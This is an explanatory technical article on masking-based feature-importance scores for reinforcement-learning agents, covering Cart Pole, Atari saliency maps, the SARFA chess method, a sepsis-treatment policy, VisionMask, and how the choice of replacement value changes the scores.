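# Masking-based feature importance and explanation stability for reinforcement-learning agents

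## What is a feature-importance score for a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent receives some information about its situation and acts on it. The situation then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number its designers set up to reflect how well the task is going. Many current agents use a neural network to turn the information into an action, and people can't tell from the network's weights why the agent chose one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to explain these choices.

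A feature-importance score is a number meant to express how much an agent's decision depended on one piece of the information it received. Each piece gets its own score. These scores are one of several kinds of explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by whether they explain the agent's overall behaviour, a particular run of events or a particular action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) sorted methods by the source of the explanation, which may be the agent's input, the critical moments in an episode, the training data or the model itself. Feature-importance methods use the input.

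### The basic terms in one task

Cart Pole is a standard practice task. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a hinge with no motor, and the cart runs along a frictionless track. At every time step the agent takes one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Before each push it receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. These four numbers make up the state, and each is a state feature.

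Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation page for the usual software version, gives the remaining rules. An episode starts with all four features at random values within 0.05 of zero. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The agent receives a reward of +1 for every step, including the last.

The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, so the highest possible return in Cart Pole is 500. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

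G = r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + ...

With γ = 0.99, the return from the start of an episode is about 99.3 if the episode lasts the full 500 steps and about 18.2 if it fails after 20 steps.

A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return. Two quantities help with this. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps following its policy. The Q-value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose that in some state, pushing right leads to an average of 100 more steps of balancing, and pushing left leads to an average of 10. Without discounting, the Q-values are 100 and 10. If the policy pushes right with probability 0.9, the value of the state is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91.

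Agents differ in which of these quantities their network outputs. Cheng and colleagues describe two common designs. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead trains the policy directly, as a network that outputs action probabilities. The type of output affects how to read an importance score, because a change of 0.3 is large for a probability but may be trivial for a Q-value in the hundreds.

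Cart Pole is unusually convenient because a person can name all four features and has some idea of what each is good for. In *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the state has 520 features in a commercial basketball game and is a screenshot in the Atari game Break Out. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) used a neural network to compress stacks of four Atari frames into 16 features. This makes the scoring manageable, but the features have no names, so a high score for one of them helps a reader only once somebody has worked out what it encodes.

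### What the score measures

An explainer is a method that assigns an importance score to each feature. Given the policy and a Cart Pole state, it returns four numbers, one for each feature. Some explainers return only positive scores, while others use positive and negative scores to show whether a feature counts for or against the chosen action. The scores for one state are a local explanation, which can be averaged over many states to give a global explanation of how the policy generally behaves.

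The scores also depend on which consequence the explainer measures. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things to explain: the agent's behaviour (its choice of action), the outcomes of that behaviour (above all the expected return), and predictions (estimates of those outcomes). They criticise earlier work for not making clear which of the three it explained.

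*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses two feature-importance scores to study neural-network policies for treating sepsis. Feature pruning cuts all the connections leading out of one input neuron and measures how the policy's overall behaviour changes, for example how far the patient's probability of survival drops in a mathematical model of the treatment. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across many observations, leaves the other features unchanged, and measures how the policy's choice of actions changes. Since the change in survival probability measures outcomes and the change in actions measures behaviour, there is no reason to expect both scores to rank the features the same way.

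Both procedures are forms of masking, which means they replace a feature's value so that the policy can no longer use the original. Pruning a feature from an ordinary first layer has exactly the same effect as feeding in a zero for it. Some replacement is unavoidable because, as Beechey and colleagues point out, a policy defines what the agent does only when it has all the features. Working out what the agent would do without some of them requires an added assumption.

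A low score does not mean that a feature is useless for the task. Qian and colleagues scored the features of three agents trained on the Atari game MsPacman. One agent, trained with the A2C algorithm, took the same action throughout the recorded play, and its importance scores were negligible for every feature. Ghosts and pellets presumably still mattered to winning, but the agent's choice of action did not vary with them.

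### A policy small enough to check by hand

Even a modest network is too large to follow with pencil and paper. The following policy has three features, x1, x2 and x3, and two actions, "left" and "right":

z = 3*x1 + x2 - 0.2

probability of "right" = 1/(1 + exp(-z))

The second line is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when z is zero and more when z is positive, so the greedy action is "right" when z is positive and "left" when it is negative. In the state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0),

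z = 1.5 - 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.8

and the probability of "right" is 0.690. The greedy action is "right".

The third feature has the largest value of the three in this state, but it does not appear in the formula, so the policy would act the same way if it were 0 or 50. The size of an input is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The size of its weight is not a safe guide either. In the state (0.1, -0.5, 1.0), x1 adds 0.3 to z and x2 subtracts 0.5, so x2 now has the larger effect although its weight is a third of x1's. As z is -0.4, the probability of "right" falls to 0.401, and the greedy action is "left".

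With a formula this short, anyone can check whether an explainer's scores are right. For a trained network, the correct scores are usually unknown, so researchers have to check against something else. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns a model of how each state leads to the next. It derives importance scores from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the next state is to each feature of the current one. The most important feature was pole angle in Cart Pole and horizontal position in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task. The study compared these results with the physics of the two tasks and counted the match as a success.

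That is reassuring about the model of the environment, but it is weaker evidence about the agent, since a policy can balance the pole tolerably while relying mostly on, say, angular velocity. An explanation that correctly reported this would look wrong to a judge who expected the angle to matter most. The explanation therefore needs to be checked against the policy itself, which is the second use of masking.

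### Producing an explanation and grading one

The first use of masking is to produce the explanation. The explainer masks a feature, measures how much the policy's output changes, and uses that change to compute the feature's score.

The second use of masking is to evaluate an existing explanation, whatever method produced it. Suppose an explainer assigns importance scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to the small policy's three features in the state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0), so x3 is ranked as most important. Replacing x3 with any other value leaves the probability of "right" at 0.690, so the explanation fails the check. The result of this check is a score for the explanation as a whole, not for individual features, and the procedure that produces it is called an evaluation metric.

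Xiong and colleagues' software has separate modules for explainers and evaluators. Several of the explainers don't use the evaluators' kind of masking. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up the network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. TabularSHAP, their own method, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent, then divides the credit for each action among the features the trees use. The evaluators still apply the same masking tests to all the explainers, on the same trained agents. For Cart Pole, the benchmark supplies a DQN agent and 125,228 recorded state-action pairs.

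Masking can be used to compute feature-importance scores or to test them, and confusing the two uses leads to bad inferences. If an explainer does well on a masking test, its ranking of features fits the way the policy's output responds to the masking used in that test. The explainer may still have produced its ranking without masking, and the kind of masking used in the test may not have been sensible.

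### Unimportance is not a standard score

Explainers score how important features are, but there is no agreed score for unimportance. Researchers instead test for it by altering the features that an explanation ranks lowest. If the ranking is right, this should have little effect on the agent.

Studies differ in how they measure a feature's effect on the agent. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual fidelity test, in which researchers remove the features that an explanation calls critical and check whether the agent does worse at its task. The dual test removes the non-critical features, which should make little difference. Xiong and colleagues instead measure changes in the policy's immediate output. Their AUM metric measures how often the action stays the same when the lowest-ranked features are masked, and PGU measures how far the output moves when a little noise is added to those features.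 AIM and PGI are the corresponding metrics for the highest-ranked features. A fifth metric, RIS, measures stability, or whether a slightly altered state gets a similar explanation.

The idea also applies outside reinforcement learning. *GANDALF* (2022), a paper on a neural network for tabular data, replaced features with random noise, starting with the most relevant in one test and the least relevant in another. Performance fell sharply in the first test and more slowly in the second. Earlier work had removed features and retrained the model. *GANDALF* did not retrain, arguing that a retrained model may work differently and so be a poor guide to the original. The same reasoning applies to a reinforcement-learning policy.

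An older paper, *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), defines a feature as unimportant within a group of states if it has the same value in all of them or if its value does not influence the output. It scores a feature by averaging the output over the states that share each value of the feature, then taking the standard deviation of those averages. This score can contradict the definition. Suppose that x1 and x3 are equal in every state of the group and x2 is constant. The average of z then rises with x3, so x3 gets a substantial score although the small policy never uses it.

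A low rank is also only relative, since some feature must rank last even when all of them matter. If a test masks the two lowest-ranked of the small policy's three features, it will mask x3 and either x1 or x2, and x1 and x2 both enter the formula. When scores can be negative, "lowest" may mean either closest to zero or most negative. Xiong and colleagues note that a feature with a strongly negative score is often a critical counterweight to the decision, and they computed their metrics under both readings.

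### Three readings of "why did it do that?"

When a Cart Pole agent pushes the cart to the right, the action can be explained in several ways. One explanation names the inputs on which the action depends. For example, the pole was leaning to the right, and with a different angle the agent would have pushed left. Another traces the computation through the network, from the four inputs through the hidden layers to the output. A third gives the purpose of the push, perhaps to stop the pole from falling or to bring the cart back towards the centre before it runs out of track.

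Masking addresses the first reading directly. Changing an input and observing the output tests whether the output depends on that input, at least if the replacement value is reasonable.

It gives less information about the other two, the steps inside the network and the purpose of the policy. One network might compute z in the small policy as 3*x1 + x2 - 0.2, and another might first compute x1 + x2 and then add 2*x1 - 0.2. Their outputs match on every possible input, so every masking experiment on the inputs gives the same result for both. Policies learned for different purposes can also have the same scores. The Farama Foundation offers a second reward scheme for Cart Pole, with 0 for each ordinary step and -1 for the step on which the agent fails. A policy that always keeps the pole up does as well as possible under either scheme, and its importance scores for the choice of action would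 be the same whichever scheme it had learned from.

Researchers have other tools for these questions. Cheng and colleagues point developers towards mechanistic methods, which examine a network's internal representations, and Xiong and colleagues list methods that explain an agent's decisions through the components of its reward. But papers on masking often don't distinguish between these readings. Xiong and colleagues define fidelity as agreement with the actual rationale behind the agent's decision, then measure it by masking or perturbing inputs and observing the output. This tests whether the output depends on those inputs, but separate evidence is needed to show that it also reveals the agent's rationale.

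## How does masking a feature produce an importance score?

An explainer first runs the policy on a state and records the output. It then masks one feature by replacing its value, leaves the others unchanged, and runs the policy again. The difference between the two outputs is that feature's score. The explainer restores the original value and repeats the process for each remaining feature. With n features, this takes n + 1 runs of the policy, one on the original state and one for each masked feature.

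The explainer has to run the policy but doesn't need access to its weights. Saulières calls such black-box methods "model-agnostic". The same procedure works on a neural network, a decision tree or a conventional chess program.

### The procedure on a small policy

The policy with three features, z = 3\*x1 + x2 - 0.2, gives "right" a probability of 0.690 in the state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0). The table shows the results when an explainer masks each feature in turn by replacing it with zero. A feature's score is the original probability of "right" minus the probability after masking.

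| Masked feature | z | Probability of "right" | Score | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 0.690 | | right |
| x1 | -0.7 | 0.332 | 0.358 | left |
| x2 | 1.3 | 0.786 | -0.096 | right |
| x3 | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0 | right |

Masking x1 removes most of the support for "right" and changes the greedy action, so x1 gets the highest score. The value of x2, -0.5, was lowering the probability of "right", so masking x2 raises that probability and gives x2 a negative score. The unused x3 correctly gets a score of zero.

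An explainer that keeps the signs ranks x2 last, below the unused x3. An explainer that takes absolute values ranks x2 second.

The sign of a masking score depends on the feature's current value as well as its weight. Since x2 has a positive weight, raising it slightly would make "right" more likely, so its gradient is positive (0.214, compared with 0.642 for x1). But masking x2 raises it from -0.5 to zero, which also makes "right" more likely and therefore produces a negative score. If x2 had already been zero, masking it would have changed nothing, even though the policy uses it.

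The importance scores also depend on which output the explainer records. If it records only the greedy action, masking x1 changes the output but masking x2 or x3 does not, so x2 looks as irrelevant as x3. Masking x1 has about 3.7 times the effect of masking x2 on the probability, and 3 times the effect on z (1.5 against 0.5). Some methods square the changes in z, which raises the ratio to 9. In this example, x1 ranks above x2 on all of these measures.

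The ranking can change with the state. In the state (0.1, -0.5, 1.0), masking x2 changes the greedy action from "left" to "right", while masking x1 raises the probability of "left" by only about 0.07.

### Blurring part of the screen

An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixels, and a single pixel rarely means much by itself. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, masked small regions instead. For each chosen point on the screen, they mixed the current frame I with a blurred copy of it, A:

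I' = I\*(1 - M) + A\*M

M is a grid of weights between 0 and 1. The weights are largest at the chosen point and fall off around it like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. This blurs one patch of the frame. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the policy still receives some sign of a ball but less information about exactly where it is.

The agents in the study used a single network with two outputs. One gave the action probabilities, and the other gave an estimate of the state's value. Greydanus and colleagues computed a separate score for each output:

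policy score = 1/2 \* (sum over actions of the squared change in the action's logit)

value score = 1/2 \* (V(I) - V(I'))²

Greydanus and colleagues used logits, the numbers that the network converts to probabilities, because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. Both scores are squares, so they show that a region matters but not whether it counts for or against an action. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a region can get a positive policy score even when blurring it has no effect on the agent's choice.

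The frames were 80 pixels square. Blurring around every pixel would take 6,400 runs of the network per frame, so the researchers scored only every fifth pixel in each direction. That leaves 256 positions, so each frame takes 257 runs, including one on the original frame. Both scores use the same runs. The researchers made saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes for each of their strong agents, which comes to about 1.5 million runs per game.

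The policy map and the value map often highlighted different parts of the screen. In Breakout, a strong strategy is to tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Before the agent began tunnelling, the value map was fairly blank. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70 frames. In Space Invaders, an alien that the agent was about to shoot appeared first in the policy map and then, as the reward came closer, in the value map. A reader who saw only the value map might conclude that the agent chose its action because of whatever was about to earn points.

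The method blurs only the current frame, so a low score doesn't rule out that the agent is using information from earlier frames, which its memory carries over. When the ball was approaching the agent's paddle in Pong, the maps highlighted the paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable movements and had overfitted to its opponent. That may be true, but the agent's memory still held the ball's position from the previous, unblurred frames, so the ball's low score shows only that the policy did not need the latest view of it.

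The researchers also tried to score the memory by shrinking its values by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They noted that the policy might simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

They also ran a test with a known answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the action an expert agent would most likely take, and trained new agents to copy the expert. They trained a control group the same way, but with random hint pixels. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games tested, lighting up at the hint pixels only for the agents that could rely on them. Among 31 students who watched a control agent and an overfitted agent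 play Breakout, 35.5% correctly picked the control agent as the more robust one before seeing the maps, and 58.1% did so afterward. This is good evidence that blurring can expose a crude shortcut at a fixed place on the screen, though most questions about a policy involve something less conspicuous.

### Removing whole objects

A heat map over pixels leaves the viewer to work out which object matters. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, masked whole objects instead. Their software searched each frame for known shapes, such as ghosts and pellets in Ms. Pacman, then painted over one object at a time with the background colour. The score of an object is the change in the Q-value of the chosen action a:

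w = Q(s, a) - Q(s without the object, a)

The score w is positive if the Q-value falls when the object disappears, and Iyer and colleagues call such an object "good". If the Q-value rises, as one might expect after the removal of a nearby ghost, w is negative and the object is "bad". They count 2k runs of the network for k objects, but storing the Q-value of the original frame reduces this to k + 1. Both figures are far below the 257 runs of the blur method, since a frame usually contains few objects. However, the explainer can score only the objects that the software recognises.

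Iyer and colleagues tested whether people could read the resulting maps. Forty participants watched short clips of Ms. Pacman and judged whether a set of saliency maps came from the same clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing, since half the maps matched. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, which suggests the maps contain usable information but take some practice to read.

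A "good" object raises the agent's estimate of its future reward. It may raise the estimate for every action, so it does not necessarily give the agent a reason to choose one action over another.

### When every Q-value moves together

Suppose an agent can take three actions, A, B and C, with Q-values of 3, 2 and 1, and chooses A. One feature of the state shows whether the agent has a spare life. When an explainer masks this feature, all three Q-values fall by 1, to 2, 1 and 0. The value of the state under the greedy policy drops from 3 to 2, so Iyer and colleagues' formula gives the feature a score of 1. But A is still the best action by the same margin, so the feature affects the agent's estimate of its return but not its choice of action.

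*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) reports the same problem in chess. In one position, the chess program Stockfish moved a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen played no part in the tactic, but removing it made White's prospects much worse whatever the move, so both the blur method's formulas and the object-masking formula marked it as important. Removing a black pawn caused a different problem. The expected result of the bishop move stayed the same, but another bishop move became more attractive, so a score based on the whole policy marked the pawn as important too.

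Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has one term for each problem. The specificity term measures how far masking lowers the chosen action's standing relative to the alternatives. SARFA converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and takes the fall in the share of the chosen action a:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(Q) over all actions)

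Δp = P(s, a) - P(s', a)

Here s' is the state after masking. If every Q-value falls by the same amount, the shares do not move and Δp is zero.

The relevance term deals with changes among the other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes shares for the rest, and compares these shares before and after masking. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Then

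K = 1/(1 + D)

so K is 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 when they are thoroughly reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

score = 2\*K\*Δp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is low if either of them is low. To score high, a feature therefore needs a specific effect on the chosen action and little effect on the ranking of the other actions.

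The table applies the formula to the spare life and to two more features of the same state.

| Masked feature | Q-values of A, B, C | Fall in Q of A | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 2, 1 | | | | |
| spare life | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| feature g | 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.243 | 1 | 0.391 |
| feature h | 3, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.243 | 0.684 | 0.358 |

The object-masking formula gives the spare life and g the same score of 1, although only g gives the agent a reason to prefer A to B. SARFA gives them different scores. Masking h, like masking the black pawn, leaves A as good as before and makes C just as attractive. SARFA is meant to give such a feature a low score, but it scores h only slightly below g. When Δp is the smaller of the two terms, the harmonic mean depends mostly on it, and K makes little difference until it is very small. D would have to rise above 5 to halve the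 score of g, and in this example it is 0.46. With only two actions, there is a single alternative, whose share among "the rest" is always 1, so the relevance term has no effect.

Whether h should get a low score is also debatable. If the agent would have been indifferent between A and C without h, then h partly explains why it chose A over C. Puri and colleagues' definition of relevance excludes this kind of reason.

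The formula has two further limits. SARFA scores are supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but Δp is negative whenever masking raises the chosen action's softmax share. For x2 in the small policy, treating z as the difference between two Q-values, the formula gives -0.212. The softmax also makes the score depend on the units of reward. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 100 and 10, and masking a feature cuts the first to 50. The first action's share is practically 1 before and after masking, so the score is practically zero. Dividing every reward by 100 would leave the best policy unchanged but make the Q-values 1 and 0.1. Cutting the first to 0.5 would then give a Δp of 0.112.

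SARFA takes about as much computation as other single-feature methods, since it needs one evaluation of the original state and one for each masked feature. Each evaluation must return a Q-value for every action. In chess, SARFA never removes a king. Removing any other piece can make some moves illegal and others legal, so the method compares only the moves that are legal in both positions.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty fairly strong chess players, who solved fifteen puzzles with one of three kinds of map or no map.

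| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' formulas | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' formula | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

SARFA's maps helped, while the other two methods' maps did considerably worse than no map. The paper describes the object-masking maps as marginally better than none, but its figures contradict this. A second test used 100 puzzles in which three experts had marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces well, with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The harmonic mean also did better than either term alone or other ways of combining them.

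These results show that SARFA picks out the pieces that strong players consider important, which is useful for a chess student. They are indirect evidence about the agent, because a program could find the right move without relying on the pieces a human would mark. The chess tests used Stockfish, which searches ahead through possible moves and is not a reinforcement-learning agent, although the researchers also showed examples from Leela, which is one.

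Removing pieces also can't show the importance of an empty square. An open file is often the reason for a rook move, but its empty squares have no pieces to remove. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces to empty squares to address this.

### Shuffling and pruning over many states

The methods above give local explanations, for one state at a time. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* scores features over a whole group of states without altering any of them. For a feature that is always 0 or 1, the paper's measure is

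importance = (q0 - q1) \* √(p0 \* p1)

where q0 and q1 are the average outputs when the feature is 0 and 1, and p0 and p1 are the shares of states with each value. The output in this case is the estimated value of the state. The score keeps its sign, and one evaluation per state is enough for all the features together. It also depends heavily on how common each value is. If the averages are 10 and 4 and the two values are equally common, the score is 3. If the feature is 1 in only 1% of states, the score falls to about 0.6, even though the difference between the averages is the same.

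Permutation importance and feature pruning both change the policy's inputs. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* applied both methods to a policy trained on a simulated treatment task, which other researchers had built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. The task groups patients' conditions into 716 clinical states, plus a starting state, and describes each condition by 47 features such as age, blood pressure and lactate. The policy chooses among 25 actions, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The only reward is 1 if the patient survives.

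The agent first learned to imitate a policy that a mathematical solver had shown to be optimal. It then trained for 25,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, in which a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. Policies in this model can have survival probabilities from 0.633 to 0.8751, and the final policy reached the maximum.

Pruning disconnects one feature at a time and recalculates the survival probability. The importance score is the change in that probability. The software follows every state the altered policy can reach and computes the probability exactly, so the score has no sampling error. Each feature requires up to 717 policy evaluations and a new calculation of the outcome. In general, the change in survival can be positive or negative, but removing an input from an optimal policy can only leave survival the same or reduce it. Permutation importance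 compares actions instead. Shuffling each of the 47 features once over 717 states takes 47 × 717 = 33,699 evaluations, plus 717 for the original actions. The resulting score measures how much the choice of action changes and has no sign.

Disconnecting the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours caused the largest fall in survival, and permutation also ranked this feature first in 93.4% of states. The agreement between the two methods is informative because several doses are often equally good in the model, so a feature can change the action without affecting survival.

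The study concludes that the policy relies almost entirely on past dosing and may have learned a simple rule, such as continuing or adjusting the last dose, that ignores how the patient is doing. If so, the policy has a serious weakness that its perfect score in the simulation doesn't reveal. The masking results make this a reasonable suspicion but don't establish it. The previous dose ranks first in 93.4% of states, but that doesn't show how far behind the other 46 features are. The policy also receives only a few hundred distinct inputs, one for each group of patients, so the network could be using the previous dose to recognise the group. It would then rely on that feature without following any rule about continuing the last dose. Either policy might fail on new patients, and telling them apart would require tests that change the dose and the patient's condition separately.

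### Learning which pixels to keep

Masking one region at a time can miss combinations of regions that matter together. If the agent needs to see both the ball and the paddle, separate scores for each may not reveal this. Shapley values are one way to divide the credit between them. Another approach is to train a second network to find a set of pixels that is enough for the agent's decision. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2025) presents such a method, called VisionMask.

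VisionMask takes a screen image s and produces one mask m for each possible action. Every pixel in a mask has a value between 0 and 1. The method then builds two altered images for each mask:

kept = s\*m + r\*(1 - m)

removed = s\*(1 - m) + r\*m

where r is the replacement value, by default the game's background. The first image shows only what the mask selects, and the second shows everything else. Training adjusts the masks to meet several demands at once. When the agent sees the image kept by the mask for its chosen action, it should still choose that action. The masks for other actions should make the chosen action less attractive. The removed image should leave the agent with no preference, so that its action probabilities are as equal as possible. A final penalty keeps the masks small, since otherwise a mask that kept the entire screen would satisfy the other demands.

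Like the other policy-based methods, this one compares the full set of action probabilities, but its scores have a different meaning. A pixel's score of 0.9 comes from a search for a small set of pixels that preserves the action, rather than from measuring a change. The scores have no sign, although a mask for an alternative action can show what would have made the agent more likely to choose it.

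VisionMask does most of its computation during training, which must be repeated for each new agent. With K actions, each training image requires 2K runs of the agent. Training must also pass gradients through the agent's network, so black-box access is not enough. Ten rounds of training took about 40 minutes for Super Mario Bros. Once trained, VisionMask produces the masks for all the actions in a single run, with no further masking experiments.

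Zuo and colleagues compared it with five other methods in six environments, using states held out of training. One of their measures was how often the agent chose the same action when it saw only the part of the image that the mask kept. The table gives these percentages for all the methods except LIME, which approximates the network locally with a simpler model. RISE masks the image at random many times and averages the results, and Explainer is an earlier method that learns masks for image classifiers.

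| Method | Super Mario Bros | Enduro | Seaquest | MsPacman | VizDoom | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur method | 16.9 | 27.4 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 92.7 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 27.9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 76.1 | 97.6 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 84.2 | 95.0 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 87.8 | 98.1 |

VisionMask came first in every comparison, but the size of its lead over the blur method and SARFA is misleading because it was trained on almost exactly this test, with images built the same way. The blur method and SARFA score the effect of removing one patch, so the patches they highlight may not be enough by themselves. The test also favours masks that keep a lot of the image. RISE did well in most games with masks that were nearly uniform over the screen, which gave the viewer very little information. Explainer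 is the fairest comparison because it also learns its masks, and VisionMask's advantage over it ranges from 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points.

The researchers also checked some masks by removing the objects they highlighted. In Super Mario Bros, VisionMask highlighted a Piranha Plant when the agent moved left. When they removed the plant, the agent jumped right. This is ordinary single-object masking, and it gives more direct evidence about that decision than the mask does. Training searches for whatever image makes the agent repeat its action, so a mask might sometimes succeed because of its own shape or edges rather than the objects it reveals.

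In a study with 63 participants, more than 89% found VisionMask's maps helpful for understanding the agents' decisions. Participants rated their own understanding but did not predict what an agent would do, so the study can't show whether the maps helped them understand the policy correctly.

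## What should stand in for a masked feature?

The explainers described so far replaced a masked feature with a zero, a blurred patch, the background colour or a value shuffled in from another state. None of these replacements was neutral, because a trained policy needs a number in every input and no number means "unknown". The feature's importance score therefore depends on the replacement as well as the policy, and two sensible replacements can give very different scores.

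### No input means "unknown"

In Cart Pole, an angle of zero means the pole is upright. Suppose the pole is leaning 8 degrees to the right and the policy pushes right. Replacing the angle with zero shows what the policy would do if the pole were upright and everything else stayed the same. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show what the policy would do without a reading of the angle.

A placeholder value that never occurs in the task, such as an angle of 999, does not solve the problem, because the network multiplies it by its weights like any other number and is likely to produce an extreme output. Beechey and colleagues considered such a placeholder and rejected it because an agent can't be expected to treat the value as missing information unless it was trained to. They also considered training a new policy on the visible features alone. That policy might observe too little to learn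 the task. Even if it did learn the task, it would have solved a different problem from the original agent's, so its actions would be poor evidence of what the original agent would do.

### Zero, the average and sampled values

The small policy, z = 3\*x1 + x2 - 0.2, gives "right" a probability of 0.690 in the state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0). Suppose x1 has ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 over the states the agent has visited, with an average of 0.5. The table shows four ways of scoring x1. In the last two, the explainer draws a replacement from two visited states, one with x1 = 0.2 and the other with 0.8.

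| Replacement for x1 | Probability of "right" after masking | Score of x1 |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.332 | 0.358 |
| average (0.5) | 0.690 | 0 |
| 0.2 or 0.8, change in the average output | 0.660 on average | 0.030 |
| 0.2 or 0.8, average absolute change | 0.475 or 0.846 | 0.185 |

Replacing x1 with its average has no effect because x1 already has that value in this state. The most influential feature in the formula therefore scores zero, the same as x3, which the policy never uses. If x2 averages zero over the visited states, its score stays at -0.096, which is larger in absolute value than x1's. Masking with the average measures how much a feature's difference from its average affects the output, so a low score may only mean that the current value is close to average.

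Sampling avoids this, but the explainer then has to combine several results into one score. Drawing 0.2 lowers the probability of "right" by 0.215, and drawing 0.8 raises it by 0.156, so the average absolute change is 0.185. If the explainer instead averages the two outputs before comparing them with the original, the rise and fall mostly cancel and the score is 0.030. The greedy action switches to "left" for one of the two draws, so a reader who saw only the 0.030 would underestimate how much the choice depends on x1. Shapley methods usually work with the average output, so the same cancellation can affect them.

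An average may also be a value that no state has. If a feature is 1 when the agent holds a key and 0 when it doesn't, the average might be 0.5.

The meaning of zero depends on how the designers scaled the inputs. If they standardised each feature to have a mean of zero, masking with zero is the same as masking with the average. In the sepsis study, pruning fed the network a zero for the previous dose. Depending on the scaling, that zero could mean no dose or a typical dose. A doctor would interpret the resulting score differently in each case. Zero is still popular because it is simple, and XRL-Bench pads masked features with zeros in its tests.

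### Filling in part of a screen

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) lists the replacements researchers had used on the screens of game-playing agents: a changed pixel colour, a grey mask, a blur and the background colour. Each of these can resemble something in the game. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur over a grey mask because a grey square may look like part of a grey object.

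Blurring can go wrong in the same way. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained agents to control two simulated robots, Fetch and Jaco, from camera images. Some agents mistook the blurred patch for the target, so the saliency map highlighted that patch whether or not anything important had been there. The researchers averaged frames from many runs and filled each masked patch with the matching part of the average frame. They judged by eye that this gave maps with fewer artefacts.

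The average frame has the same weakness as the average of x1. Anything that looks the same in every frame also appears in the average, so masking it changes nothing. The map would leave a fixed landmark blank even if the agent depended heavily on it.

Painting over an object with the background colour produces a more natural frame for some objects than for others. A Ms. Pacman agent often sees frames in which a particular pellet is missing, because it has already eaten that pellet, but during normal play it never sees a frame without Ms. Pacman.

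Blurring a masked feature also leaves some of its information in the image, as *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) shows for image classifiers. Its method searches for a small set of pixels sufficient for a classification, filling the rest of the image with a heavily blurred copy during the search. With this blurred fill, the probability of the correct class was 0.93 for a picture of a spaniel and 1.00 for a coucal, a kind of bird. With plain grey instead, the probabilities were 0.34 and 0.26. The paper interprets this drop as a measure of how much the selected pixels rely on the blurry context. VisionMask's training also uses one replacement throughout, the game's background, so its masks could depend on that background in the same way.

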